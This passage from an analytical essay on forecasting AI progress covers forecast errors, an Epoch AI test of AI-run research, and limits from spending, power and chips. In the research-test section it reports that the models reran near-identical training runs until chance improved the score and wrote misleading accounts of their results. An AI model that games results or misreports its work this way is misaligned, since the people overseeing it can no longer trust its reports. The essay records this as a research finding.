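| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts were too cautious. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old rate and the new one. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the comparable step from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

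A few people expected AI to progress faster than it did. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that by early 2026, the quantitative measures in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

These misses are less independent than a long list suggests, because a single period of fast progress upset nearly all the forecasts. Forecasters can also overcorrect. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours in February, Planned Obsolescence guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, a guess that now looks too high. Intel made a similar mistake when it forecast 30-gigahertz processors after an earlier clock-speed forecast proved much too low.

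The record of chip progress counts against predicting a slowdown in AI merely because current rates seem too high to last. It doesn't provide an estimate of how much further any contributor to AI progress can improve.

### Where AI-run research still falls short

Epoch AI tested whether AI could make a research discovery from start to finish (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. It then compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently developed and neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes.

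GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique slowed training considerably. After accounting for the slowdown, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups of the results were misleading. People would have to check such work carefully, which reduces the time it saves.

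Two newer models probably had the human paper in their training data but still did not fully match its results. GPT-6 Astra came closest by reproducing part of the published method. Carrying out a known idea therefore remained difficult, as did finding a new one.

The test is hard, because researchers publish the ideas that worked, and most human attempts to invent a better training method would presumably fail too. It also covers only one discovery. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that "progress has been exceptionally fast" and that models would have done much worse a year earlier. Their result is compatible with METR's, because AI can speed up research a good deal without completing whole projects alone.

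Models also differ from people in the ideas they favour. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals resembled the published work in broad direction, but much less in concrete approach. Because the comparison measures resemblance to human research, a good idea that nobody else had would score badly. Experts don't always agree on which ideas are good either. Anthropic built a test of research judgment from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, and estimated that human researchers agree with the test's preferred answers 77% of the time.

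Weak judgment could limit the benefit of fast coding. Thomas Kwa of METR considers the case where the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. If that work originally took half of everyone's time, even instant coding could at most double the output. This is Amdahl's law applied to research. If coding became eight times as fast and nothing else changed, the whole job would be only 1.8 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8)).

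That argument is a good reason not to infer research speed from the amount of code AI writes. It is a weaker objection to METR's estimate, which is based on how quickly Anthropic's models improved. Any bottlenecks the company's researchers met had already slowed that improvement. It is unclear whether these bottlenecks will become more severe as AI takes over the easier parts of the work.

### Limits on money, power and chips

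Of the contributors, spending has the limit that is easiest to estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure by the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold.

Moore estimated how long cleverness would last by dividing the remaining room by the rate of progress, and the same method works here. The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year, so 1% of it is $1.2 trillion. Anthropic would reach that after a 30-fold increase, or 4.9 doublings. At fourfold growth a year, or two doublings, that takes about two and a half years. Reaching 5% of the world economy would take only 14 months more. Growth at this rate therefore has to slow by about 2030, almost regardless of how much money investors and customers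 are willing to provide.

Revenue has so far grown fast enough to support the spending. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) puts leading AI companies' revenue growth at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in 2026. Part of this speed-up comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate would have risen even if neither company was speeding up.

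Power is another constraint. Epoch AI says the largest AI data centres are approaching one gigawatt, enough for about a million US homes. The performance per watt of NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs has grown about 54% a year for 16-bit arithmetic, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures. If training compute grows fivefold a year and training runs do not get longer, their power needs grow about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, a run's power needs would rise from one gigawatt to 34 gigawatts in three years. Shorter number formats and longer runs would reduce the power needed.

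Epoch AI nevertheless expects current trends to continue through 2030. That looks optimistic for training compute, because it has been growing twice as fast as the capacity of AI chips sold, and demand for those chips already exceeds supply.

Growth in spending, a large contributor, is therefore likely to slow within a few years, and the total rate will then depend on how much AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. In the earlier breakdown, spending, better chips and better algorithms supplied about 1.8, 0.6 and 1.6 doublings of effective compute a year, or 4.0 altogether. The rough calculation in the table assumes that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration METR found and that all of AI's effect comes through better algorithms. It then removes the growth in spending.

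| METR's estimate of total acceleration | Speed-up due to AI | Doublings a year from algorithms | Total if spending stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold, lowest analysis | 1.1-fold | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 1.4-fold, with other developers' models | 1.3-fold | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 2-fold, central estimate | 1.7-fold | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| 2.9-fold, highest analysis | 2.3-fold | 6.9 | 7.5 |

On the central estimate, AI's help with research would more than replace all the growth in spending, and effective compute would grow faster than the original 4.0 doublings a year. On the two lower estimates, it would grow more slowly than that. The table probably overstates the feedback, because researchers need more and more compute to test new algorithms and some algorithms only help in large training runs. The history of chips offers little guidance here, because nothing that contributed to chip progress grew so quickly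 because of the chips themselves.

### Signs that a contributor is running out

Chip supply voltages began to fall more slowly between about 1999 and 2002, but clock speeds kept rising until 2004, so people who watched only clock speeds missed the warning. The factors that contribute to AI's overall rate of progress should also change before the rate itself does.

| Measure | Recent growth | What would suggest exhaustion |
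|---|---|---|
| Compute spending by leading developers | 3- to 4-fold a year | Growth below 2-fold, with revenue slowing too |
| Computing capacity of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold a year | Growth near 1.5-fold, which better chips would supply without any extra spending |
| Training compute | 5-fold a year | A lasting fall to 2.5-fold, the growth in capacity sold |
| Reinforcement learning's share of training compute | Not public | A high share that has stopped rising |
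| Efficiency of AI systems at choosing experiments | Doubling every 3 months | A return towards 14 months, with few new methods in their work |
| ECI | 14 points a year | Several leading releases in a row on the old 6-point trend |

One slow year in a single row would be weak evidence. Chip performance per dollar, for example, hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled. A fall in several rows at once, followed by slower growth in the ECI, would be much stronger evidence.

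Outsiders cannot see the reinforcement learning figures, which would be the most direct test of whether reasoning models gave only a temporary boost. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Even with full access, the answer might be unclear, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

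A slowdown would show up in time horizons only after a delay. Over six months, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 3.2-fold, and one that doubles every seven months grows 1.8-fold. These differ by a factor of 1.75, which is small compared with the uncertainty in a single measurement. For Claude Opus 4.6, the top of METR's confidence interval was more than 12 times the bottom. Even after a year, the difference is only about threefold. If the rate halved, it could therefore take a year or more to notice, much as Moore could not yet see the change of slope in 1979.

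AI progress could appear to slow even if none of its contributors were exhausted. When models complete nearly every task in a benchmark, their scores stop rising even if the models keep improving. Kinniment and colleagues say that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so this kind of false alarm is becoming more likely. Developers or governments might also slow AI down on purpose, and growth could resume at the old rate once they stopped doing so.
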